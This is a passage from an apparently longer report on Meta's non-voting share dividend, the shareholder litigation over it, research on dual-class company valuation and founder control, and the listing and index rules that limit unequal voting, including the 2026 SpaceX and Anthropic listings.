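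A recent decision was encouraging for the plaintiffs. On 16 October, three days before Meta's board acted, the same court blocked a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to preserve its founders' voting control. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the judge found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove that Cloudflare's special committee had acted to appease the founders. The finding was preliminary and concerned a different committee, but the accusation closely resembles the one against Meta's committee.

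Meta wanted a full trial before the charter took effect. On 4 November the court refused and scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Two weeks later Meta agreed not to issue any Class C shares during the litigation, which seems to have made that hearing unnecessary. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports that the court has combined ten shareholder lawsuits into one case, with a trial in April 2027. As of early December, no judge had decided whether the plan was fair.

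The new charter still takes effect on 19 January, as Dobler (2026) notes in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*, but the new class will have no shares. Zuckerberg has waived the deadline for the dividend, according to 中财网's *Meta无投票权股息计划突遭暂停 诉讼或拖累AI资本运作* (2026). If Meta wants to raise equity before the trial ends, it can still sell Class A stock. Its choice would show whether Zuckerberg will hold back money for AI to avoid losing a percentage point or two of the vote.

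### Virtual reality, then superintelligence

In 2025 Zuckerberg told an audience, "I basically don't believe in delegation." Meta's largest bets of the past few years show how much money can depend on his judgment. The company renamed itself in October 2021 after the metaverse, a hoped-for network of shared virtual worlds. Its Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, had operating losses of $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024, a total of $57.7 billion. Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of the equity, so his share of those losses would be about $7.7 billion and other shareholders' share about $50 billion.

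Those shareholders could complain or sell their stock, but they could not replace the directors who approved the spending. At a company without a controller, losses that rose every year would probably have attracted an activist investor, who buys a stake and campaigns for new directors. Such a campaign might have saved tens of billions of dollars, but it might also have ended the work just before it produced something valuable.

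The case for patience deserves some weight. A new kind of computing device can take well over a decade to develop, and companies have to count most research costs as losses long before they know whether the research has worked. Meta could also afford the experiment, because its advertising business remained very profitable throughout. But a founder who can't be removed can continue through years of bad-looking results whether the founder is right or wrong, and outsiders can't easily tell which until late.

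Zuckerberg's priority has since moved to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quotes him on progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone", including the launch of Muse Wonder, which he called the company's first frontier model. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than twice the four years of losses at Reality Labs. The comparison is loose, because Meta can use a data centre for other work or rent it out, but it cannot recover an operating loss.

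The early results are mixed. Revenue in that quarter rose 26% from a year before, to $64.6 billion, and Zuckerberg said the investments were paying off. But costs rose 68%, and operating income fell 37%, to $13 billion. AI may not account for all of the increase in costs, since Meta has also agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to settle litigation about social media and teenagers' mental health. Investors have not turned against the strategy. At the start of December, 46 of 55 analysts rated the shares a strong buy, according to 中财网, though analysts at banks and brokers tend to be optimistic.

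Meta's change of direction illustrates the worry that founder control protects the founder rather than a mission. Zuckerberg's votes protected the metaverse project when he believed in it most, and they now protect the company's work on superintelligence.

Meta paid for its virtual reality headsets from its own profits, so it never had to persuade anyone to put in new money. For AI it expects to need investors' cash, and a founder in that situation would usually have to give up some votes to get it. Non-voting shares let Zuckerberg raise the money without doing so. Buyers can still refuse, or insist on a lower price because the shares have no vote. If the price is lower, Meta must issue more shares to raise the same amount, and existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company.

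## What research finds about the value and performance of dual-class companies

Economists have compared the value of dual-class companies with that of companies with a single class of stock. Studies of the 1990s mostly found that dual-class companies were worth less. Later work found that they start out worth more than similar single-class companies but lose the advantage after about seven years. Adams and Ferreira survey this research in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026) and call the evidence on value inconclusive, as they did in a 2008 survey.

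### Two theories of founder control

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a controller with little equity bears little of the cost of bad decisions, a view known as agency-cost theory. They expect the problem to grow as a company ages, because a founder's special skills matter most in the early years, when the plan is new and unfinished. Founders also sell stock over time but keep their votes, so they bear less and less of the cost of bad decisions.

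A controller with a small equity stake has little reason to give up the extra votes. Suppose merging a company's two classes of stock into one, known as unification, would raise its value by $1 billion. A founder with 10% of the equity would gain $100 million, and would refuse if control was worth more than that to the founder.

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani theorize that a founder wants votes to carry out a plan whose value outsiders cannot yet see, and that the other shareholders get their proportionate share of the profits if it succeeds. They call the founder's belief in such a plan "idiosyncratic vision."

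Adams and Ferreira describe Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao's formal model of a similar idea. In the model, a founder who knows their own ability better than investors do chooses between two projects. One shows its quality quickly, while the other is worth more but looks worse at first. If every share has one vote, poor early results can lead to a fight for control, so even an able founder may pick the quick project. Dual-class stock removes that pressure, but it also lets an untalented founder shirk. The model predicts that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class stock in industries where long-term projects are most valuable.

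Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, combine the two theories in an equation. In slightly simpler notation it is:

*Q*(dual) = *Q*(single) + *V* − *A*

*Q* is Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. *V* is the extra value of leadership that only dual-class stock can protect, and *A* is the extra agency cost. If both theories are right, *V* shrinks and *A* grows as a company ages, until *A* exceeds *V*. Researchers can estimate only the difference in *Q* between dual-class and single-class companies, not *V* and *A* separately. A gifted founder who wastes a lot of money may therefore look the same in the data as an ordinary founder who wastes none.

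### Votes and equity in the 1990s

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) was the first comprehensive study of American dual-class companies, with data for 1995 to 2002. About 6% of the companies in Compustat, a large database of company accounts, had dual-class stock. At these dual-class companies, officers and directors had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity.

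Because votes and equity differ at these companies, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Among dual-class companies, Tobin's q was higher where insiders owned more equity and lower where they had more votes. In *Incentives vs. Control*, an earlier version of the study, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found the same pattern for sales growth, capital spending, and research and advertising. They concluded that secure managers invest too little, while managers with more equity pursue bolder strategies. People usually fear a different agency cost at Meta, where the complaint was that Zuckerberg spent too much on virtual reality.

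Companies choose their own share structure, so a simple comparison can mislead. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this with instruments, which are facts that make dual-class stock more likely but should not otherwise affect a company's value. One was whether the company's name included a person's name. Adams and Ferreira object that such a name often signals the presence of a founder or a family, which can affect value directly. Another was whether the company was in the media industry, which the researchers had to drop because it was correlated with q.

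With instrumental variables, the effect of insiders' votes on company value almost disappeared, but the effect of their equity mostly remained. Even at companies where insiders had a majority of the votes and a minority of the equity, value tended to rise with their equity, although the instruments there were statistically weak. If this finding is right, a controller's small stake is more of a problem than the large vote. That would make Zuckerberg's agreement with Meta quite important, because it lets him sell up to half of his stake over eight years and keep the same share of the votes.

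### Cash, pay, acquisitions and investment

In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for specific decisions by controllers that could explain a dual-class company's low valuation. They used the list that Gompers and colleagues had compiled and divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity. This ratio averaged 2.2 in their largest sample, of 503 companies between 1995 and 2003. They then estimated how four outcomes changed when the ratio rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, which was between about 1.4 and 2.1 depending on the sample.

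| Outcome | Observations | Estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 2,440 company-years | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 791 company-years | $1.05 million higher |
| Buyer's share return in the five days around an acquisition announcement | 410 acquisitions | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 1,164 company-years | 27 cents lower |

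The pay effect is large, since the average chief executive in the sample received about $3.5 million a year. The effect on cash has the weakest statistical support of the four. All four effects were stronger at companies where insiders held at least half the votes.

Masulis and colleagues also looked at whether companies abandoned acquisitions that investors disliked. Among the deals with the worst market reactions, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% for companies with a low ratio of votes to equity and 0.6% for those with a high ratio. The researchers see this as evidence that secure insiders go ahead with deals that destroy value. But a founder with a good plan that investors don't understand would also ignore a fall in the share price. All the outcomes in the table except pay also rely on stock prices, which a believer in idiosyncratic vision would not accept as a test of agency-cost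 theory.

If the agency interpretation is correct, the estimate for capital spending roughly indicates how large the problem is. In the fitted equation, an extra dollar of spending raises shareholder value by 95.7 cents minus 19 cents times the ratio of insiders' share of votes to their share of equity. The equation predicts a gain of 77 cents at a company where the two shares are equal, and 10 cents at Zuckerberg's ratio of about 4.5. This is not a reliable forecast for Meta's data centres, because the equation comes from companies of twenty or thirty years ago, many of them family businesses and few of them similar to Meta.

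Masulis and colleagues checked several other explanations for their results. The ratio of insiders' votes to their equity barely changes from year to year at most companies, so managers are unlikely to be deciding to take private benefits first and then rearranging their holdings. The results also held when they controlled for past profitability, a rough measure of managers' competence, and when they compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. They could not rule out that some unmeasured difference between companies explains the results. Adams and Ferreira add that the ratio rises when insiders have either more votes or less equity, so it cannot separate the two causes.

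### Young companies and ageing ones

Most companies in these early studies were older than the later technology companies, and many were family-owned or in the media industry. Cremers and colleagues extended the evidence to 695 dual-class and 7,582 single-class companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2019. In a raw comparison, the dual-class companies had a lower average q at listing and in every later year.

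But the dual-class companies were also larger and older at listing, and were in different industries. So the researchers paired 563 of them with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them. From the candidates with between half and twice the dual-class company's assets, they chose the one with the closest profitability. This matching reversed the result at listing. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, 14% higher than their partners' 2.81.

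The premium shrank in the following years and turned into a discount about seven years after listing. With controls for size, profitability, debt and other differences, the matched companies began with a premium of 0.32 in q and had a discount of 0.23 from the ninth year onwards. Advocates of time limits on dual-class stock have used the seven-year figure, but in two of the study's three robustness tests the discount appeared only after nine years.

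Founders seem to account for much of the early premium. Dual-class companies with a founder in a top position had a q about 0.7 higher in the first year than single-class companies without one. At single-class companies, having a founder in charge made almost no difference. The premium was also limited to companies whose founders were 49 or younger, and these companies later had the steepest fall. By the seventh and eighth years, they had lost more than their initial advantage. Zuckerberg was 28 when Facebook listed, which puts Facebook in the group whose valuations started highest and fell furthest on average, although the average is a poor guide to any one company.

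This pattern could fit both theories, with the founder's vision dominating at first and agency costs later. It could also mean that investors get too excited about young founders and then calm down, but excitement alone makes it hard to explain why companies whose wedge grew lost more value. In the first eight years after listing, insiders' average equity fell from about 44% to 34% and their wedge grew from about 15 to 23 percentage points. By the seventh and eighth years, companies whose wedge had grown had lost about 0.5 in q relative to single-class companies, while the others had lost about 0.2, which was not statistically different from zero.

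The later figures come from a much smaller group. Cremers and colleagues had ownership data for 497 dual-class companies at listing, but only 199 were still in the sample with dual-class stock eight years later. Some of the rest had unified their shares, and others had left the stock market. In the full sample, only about 18% of dual-class companies unified within nine years.

Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar decline in a 2019 paper on 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. As Adams and Ferreira report, young dual-class companies traded at a premium of about 9% over single-class ones but lost it as they matured. Their profit margins and labour productivity also worsened relative to other companies, and their investment responded less to new opportunities. Kim and Michaely also found that share prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies announced a switch to dual-class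 stock, but fell when mature ones did. Combining the share classes into one raised prices by 4.4% at mature companies and had no effect at young ones.

Evidence on innovation is less settled. The 2019 paper found that dual-class companies' innovative output declined with age relative to other companies. In August 2026, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019) rewrote the paper, *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, under its original series number. The new version finds that innovative output keeps rising after companies change to dual-class stock, while other early effects fade. These effects appear mainly in industries where companies make investments that are of little use to anyone else. The two findings may be compatible if the first compares older companies with younger ones and the second follows companies after a change. But citing the 2019 version as proof that founder control eventually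 stifles innovation would overlook the later version, which points the other way.

### Whether the votes keep founders in office

Agency-cost theory suggests that controllers will stay too long. Adams and Ferreira tested this on 3,290 American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. In the ten years after listing, the chief executive who took the company public could expect to stay for 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a single-class one. For founders, the difference was only seven weeks.

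Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman reached a similar result in 2025. They compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with twice as many single-class ones. Chief executives lasted longer at dual-class companies, with a median of 5.6 years against 4.4, but the gap came entirely from acquisitions. Other companies bought 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones. Chief executives left without a sale at almost the same yearly rate, 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones. When performance was poor, chief executives in the two groups were about equally likely to lose their jobs.

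This is good news for dual-class companies, but whether a founder is chief executive is a poor measure of the founder's power. A study of turnover would count Page and Brin as having left when they gave up their executive posts, although they can still choose Alphabet's board.

Some theorists argue that dual-class stock can make a change of control easier. In a model by Daniel Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner, an incumbent who knows more than the buyer about the company's prospects holds out for a high price when selling a large block of shares. Dual-class stock lets the incumbent transfer control by selling fewer shares, which leaves less to negotiate. A study of 142 mature companies that switched to dual-class stock between 1978 and 1998 offers some support. About half had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as at similar single-class companies. Among the newer venture-backed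 companies studied by Aran and colleagues, however, those with dual-class stock were acquired half as often as the others. The theory also applies only if the controller is willing to sell, and a founder attached to a particular vision may not be.

### High returns and low valuations

According to *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), 41% of listings in 2025 had dual-class stock, up from 22.2% in 2024. Among technology companies, the share rose from 5.7% in 2014 to 36.8% in 2015.

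Ritter also calculates shareholders' returns over the three years after a listing. He measures from the first day's closing price, which excludes the usual first-day jump, and subtracts either the market's return or that of a company with a similar size and ratio of accounting value to market value.

| Listings from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Relative to the market | Relative to a similar company |
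| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Technology companies with dual-class stock clearly did best. In other industries, dual-class companies' advantage over single-class companies nearly disappears when Ritter compares each company with a similar one.

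The technology figures partly compare companies that listed in different periods. By Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class technology listings took place between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. The single-class group has many more companies from 1999 and 2000, just before the crash in internet stocks. Subtracting the market's return only partly corrects for this, because technology shares fell much further than the market. A few huge successes can also raise an average substantially. Three years is also too short to test the life-cycle theory, in which the trouble begins later.

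Higher returns are compatible with the studies that found low valuations. If a share earns $10 a year and investors want a 10% return, the share is worth $100. If they expect a controller to waste $1 of those earnings every year, they will pay only $90, and the remaining $9 still gives them 10%. Expected waste lowers the valuation but not the return, because buyers allow for it in the price.

Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference in returns between dual-class companies and the market after adjusting for risk. Adams and Ferreira describe a similar result from Scott Smart, Ramabhadran Thirumalai and Chad Zutter, who followed American companies for five years. The companies had listed between 1990 and 1998, and 253 of them had dual-class stock. The dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to their earnings, but their later returns were normal. The insiders who sold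 stock at the listing therefore paid for their control by accepting a lower price.

Investors' worries about a controller can even raise their returns. If buyers in the example want an extra 2.5 percentage points a year for the risk that the controller will behave worse than expected, the price falls to $72 and the $9 gives them a 12.5% return. Ronald Anderson and colleagues estimated that public shareholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned an extra return of about this size between 2001 and 2017, compared with shareholders in single-class companies that had no controlling family. They think the extra return compensates investors for the risk. Another possible explanation is that these families ran their companies better than the market had expected.

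Buyers can factor into a stock's price only what they foresee. Someone who bought Facebook stock in 2012 knew that some shares carried ten votes each, but could hardly have priced in a dividend of non-voting shares in 2026.

Shareholders can also earn good returns while q falls. A company without debt whose assets have a book value of $10 billion and a market value of $32 billion has a q of 3.2. If it reinvests its profits until the book value reaches $16 billion and q falls to 2.4, the company is worth $38.4 billion, and its shareholders have made 20%.

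### Strong founders get more votes

Almost every comparison above is hard to interpret because a founder whose company investors are desperate to own can insist on ten votes per share, while a founder with a weaker company may have to accept one. Suppose the stronger company would have a q of 3.4 with ordinary stock, the weaker one has a q of 2.8, and extra votes reduce q by 0.2. If only the stronger company's founder gets extra votes, a researcher sees a q of 3.2 for the dual-class company and 2.8 for the other. The extra votes appear to have raised q by 0.4, although they actually lowered it by 0.2. The figures of 3.2 and 2.8 are invented, but they are very close to the averages that Cremers and colleagues found in the first year.

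The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Founders who expect to perform badly have more reason to fear removal, so they may want extra votes more than other founders do. Whether they get those votes depends on how much investors want the stock.

In a 2022 study of nearly 6,000 American listings between 1994 and 2019, Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues found evidence that founders' bargaining power affects whether they keep control. Adams and Ferreira's survey describes the results. Founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3% of all listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, while other kinds of dual-class company did not become more common. Founders were more likely to have control when private investors had plenty of money to offer, which made it easier to put off going public. After 2006, cloud computing reduced how much capital software companies needed, and they became markedly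 more likely to list with a founder in control.

This helps explain who gets control, but not what they do with it. Laura Field and Michelle Lowry studied much the same trend and were more suspicious of founders' motives. They found that mutual funds were less likely to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies, especially where insiders' voting power far exceeded their economic stake. Professional investors may therefore dislike the arrangement but still buy the stock.

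Researchers have tried several ways around the selection problem, and none is fully convincing:

- **Matching** works only for differences that a researcher can measure. Cremers and colleagues' pairs had similar sales growth in the three years after listing, about 42% a year for dual-class companies and 40% for the others. That counts against the idea that the dual-class companies simply had better prospects, but sales growth cannot capture a founder's talent or the profits investors expected ten years later. The researchers also found no partner for 132 dual-class companies, mostly because single-class companies of the right size were missing. Giants such as Meta are the hardest to match.
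- **Instruments** need a cause of dual-class stock that has no other connection with value. Family names and the media industry did not meet that test, and nobody has found a clearly better candidate.
- **Announcements** of a change in share structure let researchers study the same company before and after. But companies choose the moment, and may make the change when they have other news or plans.

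Better evidence would come from a change that companies did not choose, and Leentje Moortgat and colleagues studied one in Belgium, where dual-class companies made up half of the Brussels stock market's value in 1930. During the 1930s the exchange tried to shame these companies by printing asterisks next to their names, and in 1934 parliament abolished the structure. For companies that had used dual-class stock from the start, share prices did not move when the asterisks appeared and fell slightly on the abolition. For companies that had adopted it later, share prices fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on the abolition.

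The Belgian results resemble the American ones if companies that had dual-class stock from the start are like young companies today and late adopters are like mature ones. Adams and Ferreira are not sure this comparison holds. They also point out that all the companies faced the same news at the same time, so their share prices were not independent observations, and the study does not correct for this. Still, it is the only one discussed here in which a legislature, rather than a founder, decided who could have extra votes.

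### A mission in the share price

Even if studies solved the selection problem, they would still measure only value to shareholders. If one founder delays a product that might hurt people, another buys a failing business run by a friend, and each decision lowers the company's value by $1 billion, Tobin's q falls by the same amount in both cases. A study of valuations would count the first founder's restraint as an agency cost, although the founder may have promised exactly that restraint when asking for the votes.

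A company can also be valued highly partly because it does not pay for harm to people who own no shares. Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health reduced its profits. If people had not been able to sue, the same harm would have cost shareholders nothing, and Meta's valuation would have looked better.

Adams and Ferreira suggest that some shareholders care about a founder's vision for its own sake and will accept a lower return to support it. In that case, the share price reflects more than expected profit. But the price still depends only on what those shareholders want, and they may admire a founder who has abandoned the original mission for something more exciting. To find out whether founders keep their promises, researchers would have to compare what founders said when they took their companies public with what they did once keeping those promises became expensive.

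## Time limits, index exclusions and listing rules

Delaware law lets a company divide its votes in almost any way its charter provides, so limits on dual-class stock have mostly come from stock exchanges, which decide which shares to list, and index providers, which decide which companies belong in benchmarks such as the S&P 500. Funds that track those benchmarks buy the included companies' shares almost automatically. Some investors have also pressed for mandatory sunset clauses.

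### How the American listing rule came about

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) long required listed companies to give each common share one vote. Bainbridge's *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19c-4* calls this the American norm for over a century. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of stock with half a vote per share. Nasdaq was winning listings from the NYSE, and expelling General Motors would have hurt the exchange. The NYSE balked at enforcing its rule, according to the D.C. Circuit's *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990). After two years it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, for permission to relax the rule.

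The SEC instead adopted its own rule, Rule 19c-4, in July 1988. It barred exchanges from listing a company that took votes away from its existing common shareholders, even if those shareholders had approved. The SEC thought such approval could be misleading because of a collective action problem. Suppose a company offers a higher dividend to anyone who swaps a voting share for a non-voting one. A small holder's vote hardly ever decides anything, so each small holder gains by taking the dividend. If most do, the founder who kept the voting shares ends up in control, an outcome the small holders might have refused if they had bargained as a group.

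The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in June 1990. Congress had allowed the SEC to amend exchange rules to further the purposes of the securities laws, and the SEC argued that fair shareholder voting was one of those purposes. The court said Congress had mainly wanted shareholders to have good information when they voted, and had left the distribution of votes to state law. If the SEC could decide how many votes a share carried, the judges saw no clear limit to its power over corporate governance. They took no position on whether one share, one vote was good policy. An adviser to institutional shareholders called the ruling "a dark day in corporate governance" in the Los Angeles Times' *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (1990).

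Exchanges could still adopt a rule like Rule 19c-4 voluntarily, and the NYSE kept the rule's text in its rulebook. In 1994 the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq's operator proposed a somewhat looser common policy. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) put it into effect, and it remains the basis of American listing rules on shareholder voting rights.

### Why the policy permits non-voting dividends

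Under the 1994 policy, the votes of existing public shareholders "cannot be disparately reduced or restricted". A company that listed with one class of stock cannot later create a super-voting class. It also cannot give extra votes to long-term shareholders, cap the votes of large holders, or offer a dividend in exchange for votes. But a company may go public with two classes and then issue more shares of both.

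The distinction depends on whether existing public shareholders lose voting power. A company has no public shareholders before it lists. People who buy one-vote shares in the offering know that the founder has ten votes per share, and they can pay less or decline to buy. The SEC applied the same reasoning to listed companies, which may sell new stock with fewer votes because buyers know the terms.

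The same reasoning applies to dividends of non-voting stock, because nobody's percentage of the votes changes when the company distributes the shares. The founder benefits only later, when the company issues non-voting stock instead of voting stock.

In 1999, the NYSE blocked a share swap meant to preserve a controller's majority. The controller had about 56% of the votes at a company with thirty-vote common stock and one-vote preferred stock. The company wanted to make acquisitions with more of the one-vote stock, but the controller would not accept less than half of the votes. The company therefore proposed to swap some of the controller's one-vote shares for new thirty-vote shares, to offset the later dilution. The NYSE did not doubt that the acquisitions were a genuine reason, but it found that the swap's main purpose was to entrench the controller. The swap differed only narrowly from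 Google's and Meta's plans for non-voting shares, which had much the same purpose. Those plans protected a founder's majority by issuing new shares without votes, whereas the swap would have given the controller more votes.

In 1998 the NYSE also stopped a company from making its twenty-vote shares convertible into one-vote shares. Public holders would have had a reason to convert, because the one-vote shares were easier to trade and fetched a higher price. An insider who owned 41% of the twenty-vote class might not have converted, and would then have held a larger percentage of the votes. Technology founders gain voting power in the same way when early investors sell ten-vote shares and those shares convert into one-vote shares. The policy allows this because the conversion term is in the company's charter before it lists.

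A pension fund for Houston firefighters told the SEC in 1994 that the policy was too weak. It wanted a limit of ten votes per share and a right for low-vote holders to elect a quarter of the board. If the high-vote class fell below 12.5% of the equity, low-vote holders would also get a vote on the other directors. The SEC declined, reasoning that people who invest in a dual-class company accept its structure. Meta's ten-vote shares are now about 13% of its stock and would fall to about half that, below the fund's proposed threshold, after the planned dividend.

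### The S&P exclusion and its reversal

The SEC's reasoning depends on buyers being able to refuse shares, but an index fund generally has to hold whatever is in its index. This became a practical problem in 2017, when Snap went public by selling only non-voting shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many pension funds, and others then lobbied index providers to bar such shares (Davis Polk, 2023).

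S&P Dow Jones Indices went further and, from the end of July 2017, refused to add any company with more than one class of stock to the S&P Composite 1500, a group of American indexes that includes the S&P 500. It explained, in a statement quoted by ETF Trends, that such companies tend to treat shareholders unequally in voting and other matters. According to Simpson Thacher's *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility* (2023), the rule also excluded companies that had several classes for other reasons and gave investors equal votes. Alphabet, Facebook and other existing members stayed in, so the rule did not affect the founders who controlled the most money.

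After a consultation in late 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) made companies with multiple share classes eligible again from 17 April 2023. Airbnb, whose founders hold twenty-vote shares, joined the S&P 500 that September.

Little evidence suggests that the exclusion changed founders' choices. Dropbox listed with unequal votes in 2018, Lyft and Pinterest in 2019, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Palantir in 2020. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled listings were much more common in 2017–2019 than before 2007, though they might have grown even faster without the exclusion. Dual-class listings jumped in 2025, two years after the reversal, so the timing is weak evidence that the reversal caused the jump.

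The exclusion probably deterred few founders. A newly listed company has to trade for a year and report a profit before it can join the S&P 500, so for most founders the penalty was years away. Founders with a small stake would also bear little of any loss in the share price.

### FTSE Russell's minimum and MSCI's separate index

Since 2017, FTSE Russell, whose Russell indexes cover most of the American market, has required at least 5% of a company's votes to be in public hands, rather than banning dual-class companies. FTSE Russell's *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS* (2026) says that investors wanted to keep out companies that offered the public little or no voting power.

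Snap could not meet this test, but most dual-class companies pass it easily. If insiders own only ten-vote shares, the public reaches 5% of the votes once it owns about 34.5% of the stock. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds 60.6% of the votes, which leaves other shareholders with nearly eight times the minimum. The rule therefore stops a founder from selling stock with no votes, but does very little about a founder who holds a majority of them.

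MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, considered a more gradual penalty. It stopped adding companies with unequal votes to several indexes while it consulted investors. It then proposed to keep such companies but reduce their weight to reflect the voting power of their listed shares, with three years' grace for existing members (MSCI, 2018). Funds that copied the index would have had to sell some of their stock in companies such as Alphabet. BlackRock, the largest fund manager and one of MSCI's main clients, objected that securities regulators, not index providers, should set voting standards, according to Business Recorder (2018).

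In October 2018, MSCI left its main indexes unchanged and announced a separate series for investors who care about voting rights (MSCI, 2018). MSCI says the series adjusts each company's weight for voting power as well as size. It puts pressure on founders only if investors move a lot of money into it.

BlackRock's argument has some force, since index providers have no democratic mandate to write company law. But the SEC had already tried to set a standard and lost in court, and an exchange that refused to list dual-class companies could lose them to a competitor.

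### The giant listings of 2026

In February 2026 FTSE Russell asked investors whether to relax its requirement that at least 5% of a company's votes be in public hands. It proposed to admit very large companies as long as their public shares carried some vote, and named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as likely listings. Too few respondents agreed, so FTSE Russell's *IPO Fast Entry and Minimum Eligibility Requirements* (2026) kept the minimum but added an exception. A large company can now join after five trading days with less than 5% of its votes in public hands, provided that the shortfall will end within twelve months and is due to lock-ups, which are agreements that stop existing holders from selling for a time after the listing.

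Finance officials from New York State, New York City, Illinois and Maryland objected in the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026). They asked what would happen if a company's share structure made 5% impossible to reach even after all lock-ups expired, and whether FTSE Russell would remove a company that missed the deadline.

The objection is sound in principle, but SpaceX is probably not an example. The officials estimated that Elon Musk would have about 80% of its votes, leaving roughly 20% for others, much of which could become publicly tradable. FTSE Russell likewise expected SpaceX to pass when its lock-ups of 180 to 366 days ended (*Russell US Equity Indexes*, 2026).

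Anthropic's case is closer. Its November offering raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic's index entry* (2026), so it sold about 5.4% of the company. Its founders' single share has 50.1% of the vote. If the remaining votes were spread evenly across the stock, public buyers would have started with about 2.7% of the vote and would have needed about 10% of the stock to reach the minimum. On that assumption, Anthropic would have had to wait to enter the index without the lock-up exception.

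MSCI planned to add Anthropic to its indexes on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). FTSE Russell scheduled its addition for 11 December, and Nasdaq scheduled the company to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. One estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) put index funds' early purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering. On 7 December, officials from five states asked FTSE Russell and Nasdaq to delay, mostly because of volatile prices rather than voting rights.

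S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered and rejected exempting giant companies from the S&P 500's requirements for profits, a year of trading and at least 10% of stock in public hands, though it loosened the public-ownership requirement for its total-market indexes. None of the three requirements concerns voting rights, and a founder-controlled company that meets them can join the S&P 500 on the same terms as any other.

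Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) defends fast entry on the grounds that an index should represent the market, and notes that a company's initial weight reflects only its publicly available shares. An index fund's exposure to Anthropic would therefore be small at first, and other investors would still set the price the fund pays. But if the buyers of more than a quarter of an offering will take the shares regardless of their voting rights, founders have less reason to offer better terms.

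### What can end a founder's extra votes

A sunset clause lets the founder keep control when the company goes public but ends that control once a set condition is met. Its effect depends heavily on which condition is chosen.

| Condition | Example | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed period | Groupon | Its share classes merged in October 2016, five years after it listed |
| Ownership threshold | Yelp | Its classes merged once high-vote shares fell below 10% of the stock, which happened in 2016 |
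| Departure | Shopify | Tobi Lütke's special founder share loses its votes if he stops being an executive, a director or a consultant working mainly for Shopify |
| Death | Snap | A founder's ten-vote shares lose their extra votes nine months after the founder dies |

Companies often combine several conditions for ending founder control. Yelp's charter had both a seven-year limit and an ownership threshold, and the threshold took effect first. Shopify's founder share depends partly on how much stock Lütke and his family keep. Anthropic's founders would lose their majority if too few of them remained.

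An ownership threshold addresses Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about controllers with little money at stake only if it is high enough. A founder with ten-vote shares loses the voting majority at 9.1% of the equity even without a threshold, so a 10% threshold takes effect only slightly earlier, when the founder still has 52.6% of the votes. A threshold of 20% or 25% would be a real constraint, though it might lead a founder to turn down useful acquisitions or financing that would dilute the stake.

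The effect of a departure clause depends on what counts as leaving. Page and Brin are still directors of Alphabet, so a clause like Shopify's, which doesn't count a founder as having left while they remain a director, would have let them keep their votes.

### The argument over a seven-year limit

In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the NYSE and Nasdaq to require a time limit in the charter of every newly listed dual-class company. Unequal voting rights would end within seven years unless shareholders extended them for up to seven more. Each class would vote separately on an extension, so a founder could not approve it alone. Neither exchange adopted the proposal.

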